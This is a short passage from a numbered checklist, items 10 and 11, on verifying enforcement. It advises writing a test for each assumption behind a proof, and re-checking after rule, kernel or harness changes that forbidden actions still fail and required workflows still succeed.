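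10. For each proof, write down its assumptions and a test for each one. Treat any assumption without a test as unverified.
11. After a change to the rules, the kernel or the harness, check again that forbidden actions fail and that every required workflow still succeeds.
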